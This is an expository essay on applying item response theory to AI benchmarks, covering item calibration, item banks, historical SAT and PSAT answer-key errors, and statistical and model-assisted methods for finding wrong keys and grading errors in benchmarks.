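Many sets of values fit equally well. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a comparison of language models across languages, explains that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference, and so each probability, unchanged. The scale therefore needs a zero, which that study sets at the average difficulty of the items. The two-parameter model also needs a unit, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving every *a* leaves the probabilities unchanged too.

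Testers often set the average ability in the calibration sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Zhuang and colleagues explain that an ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of that sample. If the tester adds ten stronger AI models and calibrates again, a model rated 1.6 might drop to 0.9 without getting any worse, and its place relative to the older models need not change.

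When abilities and item difficulties are estimated together, the errors in the item estimates don't vanish however large the sample grows, because each new test-taker adds another unknown ability along with more responses. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, avoids this known problem by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve and averaging over it. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares the two approaches on responses from only nine models. The two approaches ranked the items by difficulty in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.994, but their units differed by about a tenth in three of four categories, so the problem distorted the distances between items much more than their order.

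A more serious problem arises when an item is much too hard for the sample. Suppose that 300 pupils, all with an ability of 0, try an open-ended item with a difficulty of 4. Each has a 1.8% chance of solving it, so about five will succeed. That gives a rough estimate of the difficulty, with a standard error of about 0.4 logits, compared with 0.12 for an item of average difficulty. If the item is multiple-choice with four options, about 75 pupils would get it right by guessing and only about four more by ability. Chance alone moves the number of right answers by seven or eight in either direction, so the sample can't distinguish this item from an impossible one.

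When nobody solves an item, as happened with most of the FrontierMath Erdős problems in the first five models' runs, the responses set only a lower limit on its difficulty. They cannot show which of several unsolved items is hardest.

### Keeping an item bank

Organisations that give exams every year can't recalibrate everything from scratch each time, so they try new items out first. They often mix these items, unscored, into a live exam, where candidates make an effort because they don't know which items count. Items with too few responses are of little use. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025) estimated Rasch difficulties from the answers of 4,874 school pupils and dropped every item with fewer than 100 responses, which removed 1,425 of the 3,040 items that did not belong to a reading passage.

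Testers put new items on the old scale by using anchor items, which appear in both the old exam and the new one. Suppose this year's candidates are on average 0.5 logits more able than last year's, and the program sets zero at the average candidate's ability each year. Every anchor item will then look 0.5 logits easier than it did last year. Adding 0.5 to all of this year's abilities and difficulties, including the difficulties of the new items, puts them on last year's scale.

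*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) describes such a link in practice. Some students took exams written by AI and others took questions from standardised tests, with questions from a pre-test serving as anchors for the two groups. Anchor questions have to keep the same difficulty in both settings. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a test in different languages, using as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

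An item's difficulty can drift. If nine anchors look 0.5 easier than last year and the tenth looks 1.7 easier, something has happened to the tenth. A textbook may have printed it, or candidates may have passed it on. Testers then drop it from the anchor set and may retire it from the bank. This check works only if most anchors are sound. If candidates had seen all ten in advance, the whole drop in difficulty would look like a rise in ability. AI developers face the same risk with any public test.

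### An item bank for AI models

Patel, Rezende and McClain, three researchers at Meta, built a bank of this kind for AI (*GIM*, 2026). Specialists wrote its 820 problems, each of which took about 11 hours of work. Most require combining several kinds of reasoning about widely available knowledge. One includes a letter dated 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead, and the test-taker has to notice that ZIP codes did not exist until 1963.

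The answers often earn partial credit, so Patel and colleagues adapted the two-parameter model to scores between 0 and 1. They took the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score, and fitted it as a(θ − b) plus an adjustment for how lenient the marker is. Five language models marked the answers, comparing each one with the specialists' reference answer or list of criteria. The test-takers were 53 configurations, nearly all of them an AI model running with a particular limit on its reasoning. The researchers estimated all abilities, difficulties, discriminations and leniencies together.

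The estimated abilities correlate at about 0.99 with plain average scores, so the model barely changes the ranking. It is mainly useful for handling missing answers. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer in 2.3% of attempts for technical reasons, and its average fell below that of the next setting down. When Patel and colleagues treated those attempts as missing instead of wrong, the highest setting ranked above the next one down.

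They also removed each of the 47 published configurations in turn, recalibrated the items on the others, and rescored the one removed. No ability estimate changed by more than 0.063 logits, on a ranking that spans about three. This is good evidence that the item calibration doesn't depend on any single configuration. It is weaker evidence that the calibration would hold for a new kind of model, because most configurations had close variants left in the sample, such as the same model with a different reasoning limit.

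The best AI configuration has an ability of about 1.6, while many items have difficulties above that, up to 14.9. Patel and colleagues conclude that the test still has plenty of room for stronger models, and the scores support this, since the strongest model got full marks on only 39% of the problems. The exact values of the highest difficulties are less reliable. For example, a model with an ability of 1.6 would score about 16% on an item with a = 0.2 and b = 10. The estimate of 10 comes from extending a nearly flat line far beyond the most able test-taker until it reaches 50%. A stronger model might reach 50% at an ability of 4, or never reach it if the specialists' criteria were wrong.

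To handle drift in the bank, Patel and colleagues published 615 problems, kept 205 private, and intend to investigate any model that does suspiciously better on the public ones. They would retire any item that a model has evidently memorised and recalibrate the rest.

### Enough test-takers, and the right ones

These formulas don't include the test author's ability. A teacher can calibrate items that she finds impossible if she has a correct key and enough test-takers, some of whom can solve them. The five markers in GIM partly illustrate this. They were mostly small, cheap models, yet their rankings of the 53 configurations agreed almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.996. But all five relied on the specialists' answers, so their agreement can't show that those answers were right.

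Finding enough test-takers is difficult in AI testing. A school exam can have thousands of candidates and 40 items, whereas an AI benchmark may have thousands of items and a few dozen models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public collection of AI test results with 11 to 252 models per dataset. In simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items improved the estimates of ability, but only adding models clearly improved the estimates of difficulty and discrimination.

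The models are also less varied than their number suggests. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, only 869 of the 1,000 listed language models are distinct, and these cover only 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper treats this as harmless for estimating difficulty because there are so many responses. That seems too optimistic, since twenty slightly altered copies of one model will mostly give the same answer to an item, so each extra copy adds little information.

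Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much such samples matter. They simulated response tables using realistic item properties and ability distributions from six AI benchmarks, so they knew the true values that the estimates should recover. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, they compared four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values; variational inference, which approximates the same result faster; and a neural network. Zhou, Huang and colleagues introduced the neural network in *Lost in Benchmarks?* to fit the four-parameter model to AI test results.

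The classical methods sometimes could not finish on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle the size gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI systems or when the systems' abilities did not follow a bell curve, for instance when they formed a weak cluster and a strong one. Jiang and colleagues simulated the responses with the same kinds of statistical model that they then fitted. Real benchmarks contain related items, measure several abilities and have faulty answer keys, so these methods are unlikely to do better on them. Anyone who ranks twenty AI systems this way should at least check that the plain average gives a similar order.

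Difficulty estimates can also shift when the sample of test-takers changes. *RIDE* (2025) reports that adding five language models to an original 35 left the order of difficulty of 2,000 mathematics items almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 1.00 after rounding. But the original models still made up seven eighths of the sample, so a large change was unlikely. A sample made up mostly of a new type of model would be a stricter test of whether the order is stable.

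Difficulty differs more between people and machines. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares difficulty estimated from language models' responses with human measures, including experts' ratings. The correlations were positive but weak on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative on the harder test MMLU-Pro. Part of the mismatch may come from the experts, who also predict difficulty for people badly. Even so, all these difficulty models describe a particular population, and a tester has no good reason to assume that an item is as hard for an AI system as it is for people.

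### Difficulty from the item itself

If testers could calculate a question's difficulty from its content, they would not need a sample of people who can solve it. The psychologist Susan Embretson developed this idea in her cognitive design system. The designer starts with a theory of the mental steps a task requires, then builds questions with chosen amounts of each step. In the 1990s she applied it to matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker finds the missing figure in a grid. The more rules a puzzle combines, the more the solver has to keep in mind.

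The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, expresses the idea as an equation. It replaces each item's separate difficulty in the Rasch model with a weighted sum of its features:

b = η₀ + η₁q₁ + η₂q₂ + …

Each q is the amount of one feature in the item, and each η (eta) is the difficulty that one unit of that feature adds. Suppose responses to puzzles with one to five rules give a difficulty of b = −2 + 0.8 × (number of rules). A puzzle with five rules then has a difficulty of 2, and the predicted difficulty of an untried puzzle with ten rules is 6.

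But the weights still come from people's responses to easier puzzles. A person may fail at ten rules because they can't keep them all in mind, while ten rules may be no harder than five for a computer program with ample memory. The equation would then predict difficulty for people but not for the program.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, defined difficulty without reference to people. In his C-tests, from the late 1990s, the test-taker continues a sequence of letters. After a, d, g, j comes m, because each step moves forward three letters. After a, a, z, c, y, e, x comes g, because the sequence alternates between one series that goes backwards and another that goes forwards by two. A sequence's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest computer program that produces it, measured as the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it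 takes to run. The designer discards sequences with a rival explanation of similar simplicity, which avoids the problem of 2, 4, 8 having two reasonable continuations.

People's success on the tests fell as the calculated complexity rose. The definition of complexity isn't capped at human ability, so a designer can specify a level that no person could handle. But finding the simplest program means searching through all the simpler ones, and each extra unit of complexity roughly doubles the work, so adding 20 units makes the search about a million times longer. A designer can avoid the search by writing a long program and using its output, but a shorter program that they missed may produce the same letters, making the item easier than its labeled complexity suggests.

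C-tests also measure a narrow skill. A test-taker with enough computing power can run the same search as the designer without being able to do anything else. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a short program could get ordinary human scores on several IQ tests, which use similar material. C-tests can rank sequence puzzles by difficulty beyond the human range, but a high score on them is weak evidence of ability in medicine or law.

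ADeLe, a more recent project involving Hernández-Orallo, covers far more kinds of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 demands that an item can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding what other people believe. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ with examples. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 AI benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with a consensus of five people.

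To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for this knowledge, and plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand. They define the model's ability as the level at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of these questions and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower its overall success rate to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The estimate doesn't depend on other models' results, so it doesn't change when stronger models are released.

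GPT-4o was less able than some of the models it helped to measure, solving 71% of the items while OpenAI's o1 solved 84%. The ratings still helped to predict which items each model would solve, and did so better than the main alternatives on unfamiliar benchmarks. So recognising what a question demands seems to take less ability than answering it, at least up to level 5.

So far, the ADeLe battery contains very few good items at level 5+, which covers everything from 5 upwards. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide these items into levels from 5 to 10+, because they expect a single scale from 0 to 10 to strain the best human and machine raters. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature* in 2026, they add that they want the categories to be understandable to people, which may exclude abilities that people lack.

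The new levels would also need checking. A rater who can't follow the reasoning in two items may call one a 7 and the other an 8 because the second is longer or uses more technical vocabulary. To find out whether the 8 is harder, someone would have to give both items to test-takers who can solve at least one of them, and score the answers with correct keys.

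## Finding wrong answers in the key

In October 1980 about 830,000 American high-school students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college admission test. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, got 48 of the 50 mathematics questions right according to the key. TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids* recounts that he was convinced his answer to question 44 was also correct, and he built a model to prove it. ETS, which ran the test, had to accept that he was right.

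### The pyramids and the rolling circle

Question 44 showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base. Apart from the square, all their faces were equilateral triangles of the same size. Students had to imagine placing a triangular face of one pyramid exactly on a triangular face of the other and say how many faces of the resulting solid were exposed. ETS's answer was seven, because the pyramids have four and five faces, nine in total, and the two that touch are hidden.

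According to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, Lowen noticed that in two places a face of one pyramid lies flush with a face of the other, forming a single flat face, so the combined solid has five faces. Neighbouring faces of the triangular pyramid meet at about 70.5°, and neighbouring triangular faces of the square pyramid meet at about 109.5°. Along two of the edges where the pyramids join, these angles add up to exactly 180°.

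ETS raised almost 250,000 scores by one to ten points, at a cost of $110,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that Lawrence Denenberg, a doctoral student in applied mathematics, then found a way to get eight, by placing one pyramid inside the other. An ETS spokesman agreed that this was also correct but refused to change the scores again, because the test was not meant for professors or graduate students. That choice is defensible on a test of school pupils' aptitude, but on a test meant to rank doctoral students it would penalise some of them for finding a correct answer that the author had missed.

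The May 1982 SAT also had a wrong answer in its key. Circle A rolls around circle B, which has three times its radius, and test-takers had to work out how many revolutions A has made when its centre first returns to its starting point. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) lists all five options: 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9. The key was 3, because B's circumference is three times A's, but the correct answer is 4, which was not an option.

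A rolling circle turns once each time its centre travels a distance equal to its circumference. The centre of A moves around a circle whose radius is the sum of the two radii, or four times A's own, so A turns four times. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* gives a version that readers can test with two coins of the same size. One coin rolled around the other turns twice, although most people expect it to turn once. Three students in New York separately proved the SAT's answer wrong, and the College Board, which sponsors the test, rescored 300,000 tests without the question.

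Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) found in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* that the circle question was also ambiguous, because it did not specify a frame of reference. For example, an observer who turned with the line joining the two centres would count three revolutions. Almost nobody noticed the ambiguity.

ETS checked its tests before using them. In *Tempting the Medicine Freaks*, Owen (1985) drew on confidential reviews of the same May 1982 SAT. Colleagues of the person who assembled the test answered every question and wrote comments. An outside committee also reviewed each test, but ETS sent its members the key along with the questions, which makes it tempting to check that the expected answer seems reasonable instead of solving the question. Owen was a journalist and a harsh critic of ETS. The comments he quotes are about verbal questions, so they don't show how anyone checked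 the circle question, but even a reviewer who solved it without the key could easily have answered 3.

### Why 830,000 responses gave no clue

Both errors were found because students complained. Math Lair credits a New York law that let test-takers obtain the questions and the key. The law had passed less than two years before the pyramid case became public. ETS had already used the pyramid question on an SAT in 1979. The law also exposed a flawed question on the October 1980 SAT, which asked which row of numbers contained both the square of an integer and the cube of a different integer. The keyed answer was a row with 9 and 8, which are 3² and 2³. Michael Galligan, also 17, pointed out that a row with 4 and 8 works too, because 4 is the square of −2 and 8 is the cube of 2.

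Checking the responses would be a more convenient way to find errors in the key, but it can miss them. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined almost 830,000 students' responses to the pyramid question and concluded that even a detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake.

Testers usually look for a wrong key by checking whether success on an item rises with ability. It normally does if the key is right, but if the key is wrong, success falls once people are able enough to find the correct answer. Testers often summarise this with the item-total correlation, the correlation between the mark on one item and the score on the whole test. A negative value means people who did well on the test tended to be marked wrong on this item.

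The correlation turns negative only if enough test-takers notice the author's mistake. Suppose a low group hardly understands a question and chooses the keyed answer 25% of the time. A middle group reasons as the author did and chooses it 70% of the time. A top group notices the mistake and chooses it 20% of the time. The table gives each group's score on the whole test, on a scale where 0 is average, and its share of two samples.

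| Group | Score | Chooses the keyed answer | Share of ordinary sample | Share of able sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | −1 | 25% | 40% | 5% |
| middle | 0.5 | 70% | 55% | 35% |
| top | 2 | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| *Item-total correlation* | | | *+0.29* | *−0.35* |

In the ordinary sample, about half the test-takers choose the keyed answer and the correlation is +0.29, so the item looks sound and of medium difficulty. In the able sample, the correlation is −0.35, a clear warning that the key may be wrong. If the ratio of the low group to the middle group stays at 40 to 55, the correlation remains positive until the top group makes up about a quarter of the sample. Test-takers more able than the author can therefore make her key easier to check, as long as there are enough of them.

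With 830,000 test-takers, however, a tester doesn't have to rely on one correlation. The top 5% would be more than 40,000 people, enough for a graph of success against ability to show the drop clearly. Wainer found no clue even in a detailed analysis, so the pyramid question probably had no such drop, which would mean that most of the best scorers also chose seven.

The number of changed scores is consistent with this. About three in ten of all the students had their scores changed, presumably mostly those who had chosen five. But few of them can have reasoned as Lowen did, or the best scorers would have stood out. Some probably guessed, and others may have counted only the five faces of the square pyramid, but they all marked the same letter on the answer sheet.

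In the circle question, the options themselves may have hidden the error, because the correct answer, 4, was not among them. A student who worked out 4 had the best chance of getting the mark by guessing that the author intended 3, so an able student could end up agreeing with a key she knew was wrong. If the question had asked for a number instead of offering options, at least some students would have written 4.

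Clerical mistakes are easier to find. Suppose the author knows that the answer is C but someone types B into the key. Test-takers who know the answer will choose C and be marked wrong, so the success rate will fall as ability rises. Stahl and Applegate (2013), in *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, simulated such mistakes on a computerised test that chooses questions to suit each candidate's ability. In each of ten runs with 1,200 simulated candidates, they gave eight items wrong keys. They flagged an item if no more than 20% of candidates were scored right, it looked much harder than its recorded difficulty, and its upper asymptote *d* was 0.4 or less. This caught 68 of the 80 wrong keys and flagged none of the sound items. Seven of the 12 misses involved the same item, the hardest of the eight.

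In that simulation, any candidate who solved a miskeyed item lost the mark, and no candidate made the same mistake as the author. The method would do much worse on a question like the pyramid one, which most of the best students also get wrong.

These checks also need most of the key to be right, because each compares one item with the rest of the test. Garcia (1992), in *Miskey Cues*, analysed the same responses twice, once with the correct key and once with every other item miskeyed. With the faulty key, the test-takers bunched together and the order of item difficulty was scrambled. The bunching was a warning sign, but only someone who knew the questions well enough to predict their order of difficulty could have seen that the order was wrong.

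### Letting AI systems audit the key

A benchmark that developers use for years is a promising place to look for wrong keys, because it collects responses from better and better AI systems, some of which may know more than the people who wrote it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses responses from 114 models, ranging from small ones to the strongest available, to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks consist of factual multiple-choice questions. In the other four, the test-taker chooses the best among answers written by AI systems.

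Their method starts from *d* in the four-parameter model, which should be low if strong models keep missing the keyed answer. But the estimates tend to be extreme, either high or low. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had a *d* above 0.999, so *d* is little help in deciding which items to check first. The fitting program can also settle on a poor solution, as it did when it gave an item with a wrong key a *d* of 0.73.

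Land and Bikel therefore fit two curves to each item, one with *d* = 1, where the chance of matching the key can only rise with ability, and one with *d* = 0, where it can only fall. For each curve they calculate the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the observed responses, and divide it by the number of models. The item's score is the falling curve's result minus the rising curve's. A positive score means that stronger models are more likely to reject the key.

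For example, suppose six of ten weak models match the key, but only one of ten strong models does. A falling curve can fit this exactly by giving the weak models a 60% chance of matching and the strong models a 10% chance. The best a rising curve can do is give all twenty models the same chance, 35%. The falling curve makes the observed responses about 19 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 3, and dividing it by the twenty models gives a score of 0.15.

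Land and Bikel report that 95% of the 200 items with the highest scores had wrong keys, leaving out items with no single best answer. In one item, the keyed answer was an essay on Japanese business etiquette that told readers to expect women to take the lead in meetings. Of the 874 items with positive scores, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other items.

A much simpler method, which ranked items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the key, came close, with 91.5% among the top 200. Counting all the models equally gave only 73.5%. Most of the success therefore seems to come from having strong test-takers and giving their answers more weight, while comparing the curves adds a few percentage points.

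The 95% depends on who decided that a key was wrong. Nobody could review some 20,000 items by hand, so OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged each key after reading strong models' arguments for and against it. But the items had high scores because strong models rejected their keys. If strong models share a mistake, they will reject a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well agree with them. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 test-takers, and the ranking of items hardly changed. GPT-5.4's own answers therefore did not produce the result, but it may still share a mistake with the other models. Land and Bikel also read the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes accepted a key when the item had no single best answer.

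A low *d* can also mean that an item is too hard for every model. The science questions in GPQA Diamond have wrong options that are meant to look plausible. Weak models may guess and match the key a quarter of the time, while stronger models all reason their way to the same wrong option. Stronger models then do worse on the item even though the key is right, and Land and Bikel concede that they can't tell this from a wrong key using the responses. Six of the 165 GPQA items had positive scores. One is about which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry, and the answer strong models choose most often differs from the key. Land and Bikel count all six as false alarms, but they assumed that GPQA's keys were correct because checking them takes an expert, so some of the six may be real errors.

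The method needs a large and varied group of models. Among the top 100 items, precision (the share of flagged items that really are faulty) was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57 and 90% with 29, but only 71% with seven. The method also can't score an item on which all the models agree. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 such items and examined by hand the 27 on which every model rejected the key. On nearly all the others, every model agreed with the key. If the item's author and all the models had made the same mistake on one of these, nothing would have drawn attention to it.

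Unusually high agreement with wrong keys can also suggest that a test-taker was fitted to the test. Skywork-Reward V2, a model built to judge the quality of answers, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on the comparison benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have learned from data that overlapped with these benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but the responses aren't enough to tell which.

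### Items that don't fit the rest of the test

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for faulty items by comparing items with one another. Their method builds on the common practice of summarising an AI model's ability by its total score. If the total contains all the information about ability, the Rasch model must hold, and the chance of success on every item rises with the same ability. AI models that solve one item should then be at least as likely as others to solve any other item. An item that correlates negatively with many others is therefore suspicious.

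Truong and colleagues gave human reviewers the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a native speaker reviewed an exam in Thai. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the 50 items had real flaws. This figure isn't directly comparable with Land and Bikel's 95%, because it comes from human reviewers and counts ambiguous questions and faulty grading as well as wrong keys.

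Many of the flaws would have been easy to avoid. In GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, some answers in the key were calculated as if depreciation or percentage growth changed an amount by the same sum every year. The grading program accepted "$7" for one question but not "$7.00". An earlier review had found 88 invalid questions among the 997 that Truong and colleagues used, and their reviewer found 16 more.

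They also tried using OpenAI's o1 for a first review of 100 GSM8K questions. The questions it flagged as invalid almost always were. About 30 were invalid, but 93% of those had grading problems like the one with "$7.00", so the trial shows little about whether a model can recognise a wrong answer in the key.

The flags became more accurate as Truong and colleagues added larger and newer models, as one would expect if able test-takers make errors in the key visible. But each step also increased the number of models, which may explain part of the improvement. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

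An item with a correct key can also have a negative correlation if it requires a different skill from the rest of the test, because models that are good at the other items may do badly on it. In a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, one item asked in heavy slang for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" meant a woman. Models that wrote about an actual bird got better scores than models that understood the request.

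The share of disagreements with the key in which the key is wrong varies widely. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grading in 148 of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question if at least half the models agreed on an answer other than the key's. An automated checker compared 998 of the flagged questions with published sources and found the key wrong in 23.8% and correct in 65.4%. One possible reason for the lower error rate is that the audit counted weak models as much as strong ones, a method that also gave the worst results in Land and Bikel's comparison.

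### From a flag to a corrected key

These methods can reduce the number of questions that need checking, but someone still has to find out whether each suspect key is wrong. A tester can flag the item, have someone solve it independently, check the competing answers, and then correct the key if needed.

A question can be flagged for a possible wrong key because of its statistics, because almost nobody gets it right, or because of complaints. A simple rule can be enough for a short exam. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, checked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on images, or referred to other parts of the exam.

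Any set of flags will miss some errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its statistical flags with expert reviews of 373 questions and found that they caught only 22% to 44% of the flawed ones, though these figures are rough because only nine questions were flawed. Checking a random sample of unflagged items is therefore also worthwhile, since it gives some idea of how many errors remain. Complaints can reveal mistakes that most test-takers share with the author, because one person with a good argument is enough. On the teacher's exam from the beginning, statistics would help little if most of her former pupils had made her mistake on question 31, but the one pupil who got it right could object if she let the class see the key.

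The next step is for someone to solve the question without seeing the key or the most popular answer. Otherwise they may accept the expected answer, as the SAT committee could have done. Preferably, this person learned the subject elsewhere or uses a different method. For the pyramid question, a second reviewer who subtracted two from nine would have confirmed the wrong key, but one who built the solid out of cardboard would have found the error.

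If the new solution differs from the key, an expert has to compare the arguments. The ETS staff had not noticed that the faces were flush, but they could see it once Lowen pointed it out. For a mathematical statement, the expert could use Lean, if the translation into Lean matches the question. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests such translations with automatic checks, some of them numerical, and sends the suspicious ones to experts. In one collection, eight of the 12 flagged translations had defects, and the other four were flagged because of mistakes in setting up the checker.

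In a subject where no proof or outcome can settle the answer, the expert may be unable to decide whether the key is right. Replacing the key with the answer strong models give most often would be risky, because 65% of the flagged keys in the cybersecurity audit were correct. Leaving the item out of the score until someone can resolve it is safer, although this may remove some of the hardest items.

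The right correction depends on what was wrong. ETS gave credit for the answer five on the pyramid question. The College Board did not score the circle question because none of its options was correct. An ambiguous question may need several accepted answers or new wording. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, checks the question, the final answer and the explanation separately, since correcting one may leave a mistake in another.

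Corrections also have to be made in every copy of a question. Land and Bikel found that newer benchmarks had inherited wrong keys from older ones, sometimes in many variants of the same question. Once an item's key has changed, its recorded difficulty is no longer valid, because it was estimated from responses scored with the wrong key. The tester has to rescore those responses and estimate the difficulty again.

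## How errors in keys and grading change the ranking

Checks and complaints rarely remove every wrong answer from a key, and the people or programs that grade open-ended answers also make mistakes. The ranking can still be correct despite many errors if they affect all test-takers alike, but a few errors that favour a weaker test-taker can be enough to place them above a stronger one.

### Errors that affect everyone alike

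One formula covers both wrong keys and bad grading. Let p be the proportion of items that a test-taker truly answers correctly. Suppose the scoring credits a right answer with probability s and a wrong answer with probability f. Right answers then add sp to the expected score and wrong answers add f(1 − p), so

observed score = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

With perfect scoring, s is 1, f is 0, and the observed score equals p. A wrong key lowers s, because right answers to that item lose the mark, and raises f if some test-takers give the wrong answer in the key. A grader who can't follow an unusual but correct proof lowers s, and one who overlooks a gap in a proof raises f.

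Suppose A answers 90% of the items correctly and B answers 80%, and the grader credits 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones for both. A's expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and B's is 74%. A is still ahead, but by 8 points instead of 10. Expected scores keep the correct order for any number of test-takers, as long as the grader credits right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones and both rates are the same for everyone. If the two rates are equal, everyone has the same expected score, and if wrong answers are credited at the higher rate, the order reverses.

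A smaller gap is harder to tell from luck. If all the answers are independent, a perfectly scored test needs 100 items for A's expected lead to be twice its standard error, and a test with these grading errors needs about 210. Equal errors therefore have much the same effect as shortening the test, and adding items makes up for them. The difference s − f, which sets how much the gaps shrink, is called Youden's J statistic. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) uses it to explain how testers should compare AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

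### Errors that favour the weaker test-taker

Now suppose 10% of the items have wrong keys because the author made mistakes on them. A solves 95% of the correctly keyed items and never repeats the author's mistakes. B solves 90% of the correctly keyed items and repeats the author's mistake on half of the miskeyed ones.

| | Credit on sound items | Credit on miskeyed items | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
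| A | 95% | 0% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 85.5% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% |

B ranks first, but if A also solves 95% of the miskeyed items, A's true score is 95% and B's is at most 86%. The formula still applies to both, but with different values. A gets credit for 90% of right answers and no wrong ones. If B solves the miskeyed items on which B doesn't repeat the mistake, B gets credit for 94% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones.

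To find out when this happens in general, let m be the share of miskeyed items, x the share of sound items that a test-taker solves, and r the share of miskeyed items on which the test-taker gives the wrong answer in the key. A has the higher expected score exactly when

(1 − m)(x_A − x_B) > m(r_B − r_A)

In the example, A gains 4.5 points on the sound items and B gains 5 on the others. The condition also shows how large a lead wrong keys can reverse. If 2% of the keys are wrong, they cannot reverse a lead of more than about 2 points on the sound items, even if B repeats all the author's mistakes and A repeats none. If 10% are wrong, they can reverse a lead of up to 11 points. If 42% are wrong, a 5-point lead disappears if B matches the wrong keys 7 percentage points more often than A does.

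Grading errors can reverse the order in the same way if the grader is less accurate on A's answers than on B's. Suppose A is right 90% of the time but often uses methods the grader doesn't know, so the grader credits only 80% of A's right answers. B is right 80% of the time with textbook methods, and the grader credits 95% of B's right answers. If the grader also credits 5% of wrong answers from both, the expected scores are 72.5% for A and 77% for B. B scores higher about 77% of the time on a test of 100 items and about 99% of the time on a test of 1,000. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes this point about AI judges that compare two versions of a system. If the judge is equally accurate on both, its errors only rescale the difference. Otherwise they add a bias that more tasks don't remove.

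A grader can reverse a ranking even if it treats all test-takers the same on every item. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. A solves 85% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, while B solves 95% and 35%, so A is ahead by 67.5% to 65%. The grader credits 95% of right answers to easy items, 50% of right answers to hard items, and 5% of wrong answers to either. A's expected score is then 54.5% and B's is 55.6%, because the grader makes most of its errors on the hard items, where A is better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that uneven performance of this kind can bias an evaluation, and proposes estimating a judge's error rates separately for different kinds of answer.

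### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath's problems with known answers are a good case for testing whether real errors are equal enough to preserve the order, because so many of the problems were faulty. When Epoch AI first released them, it estimated that 7% had errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, by the final count in June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

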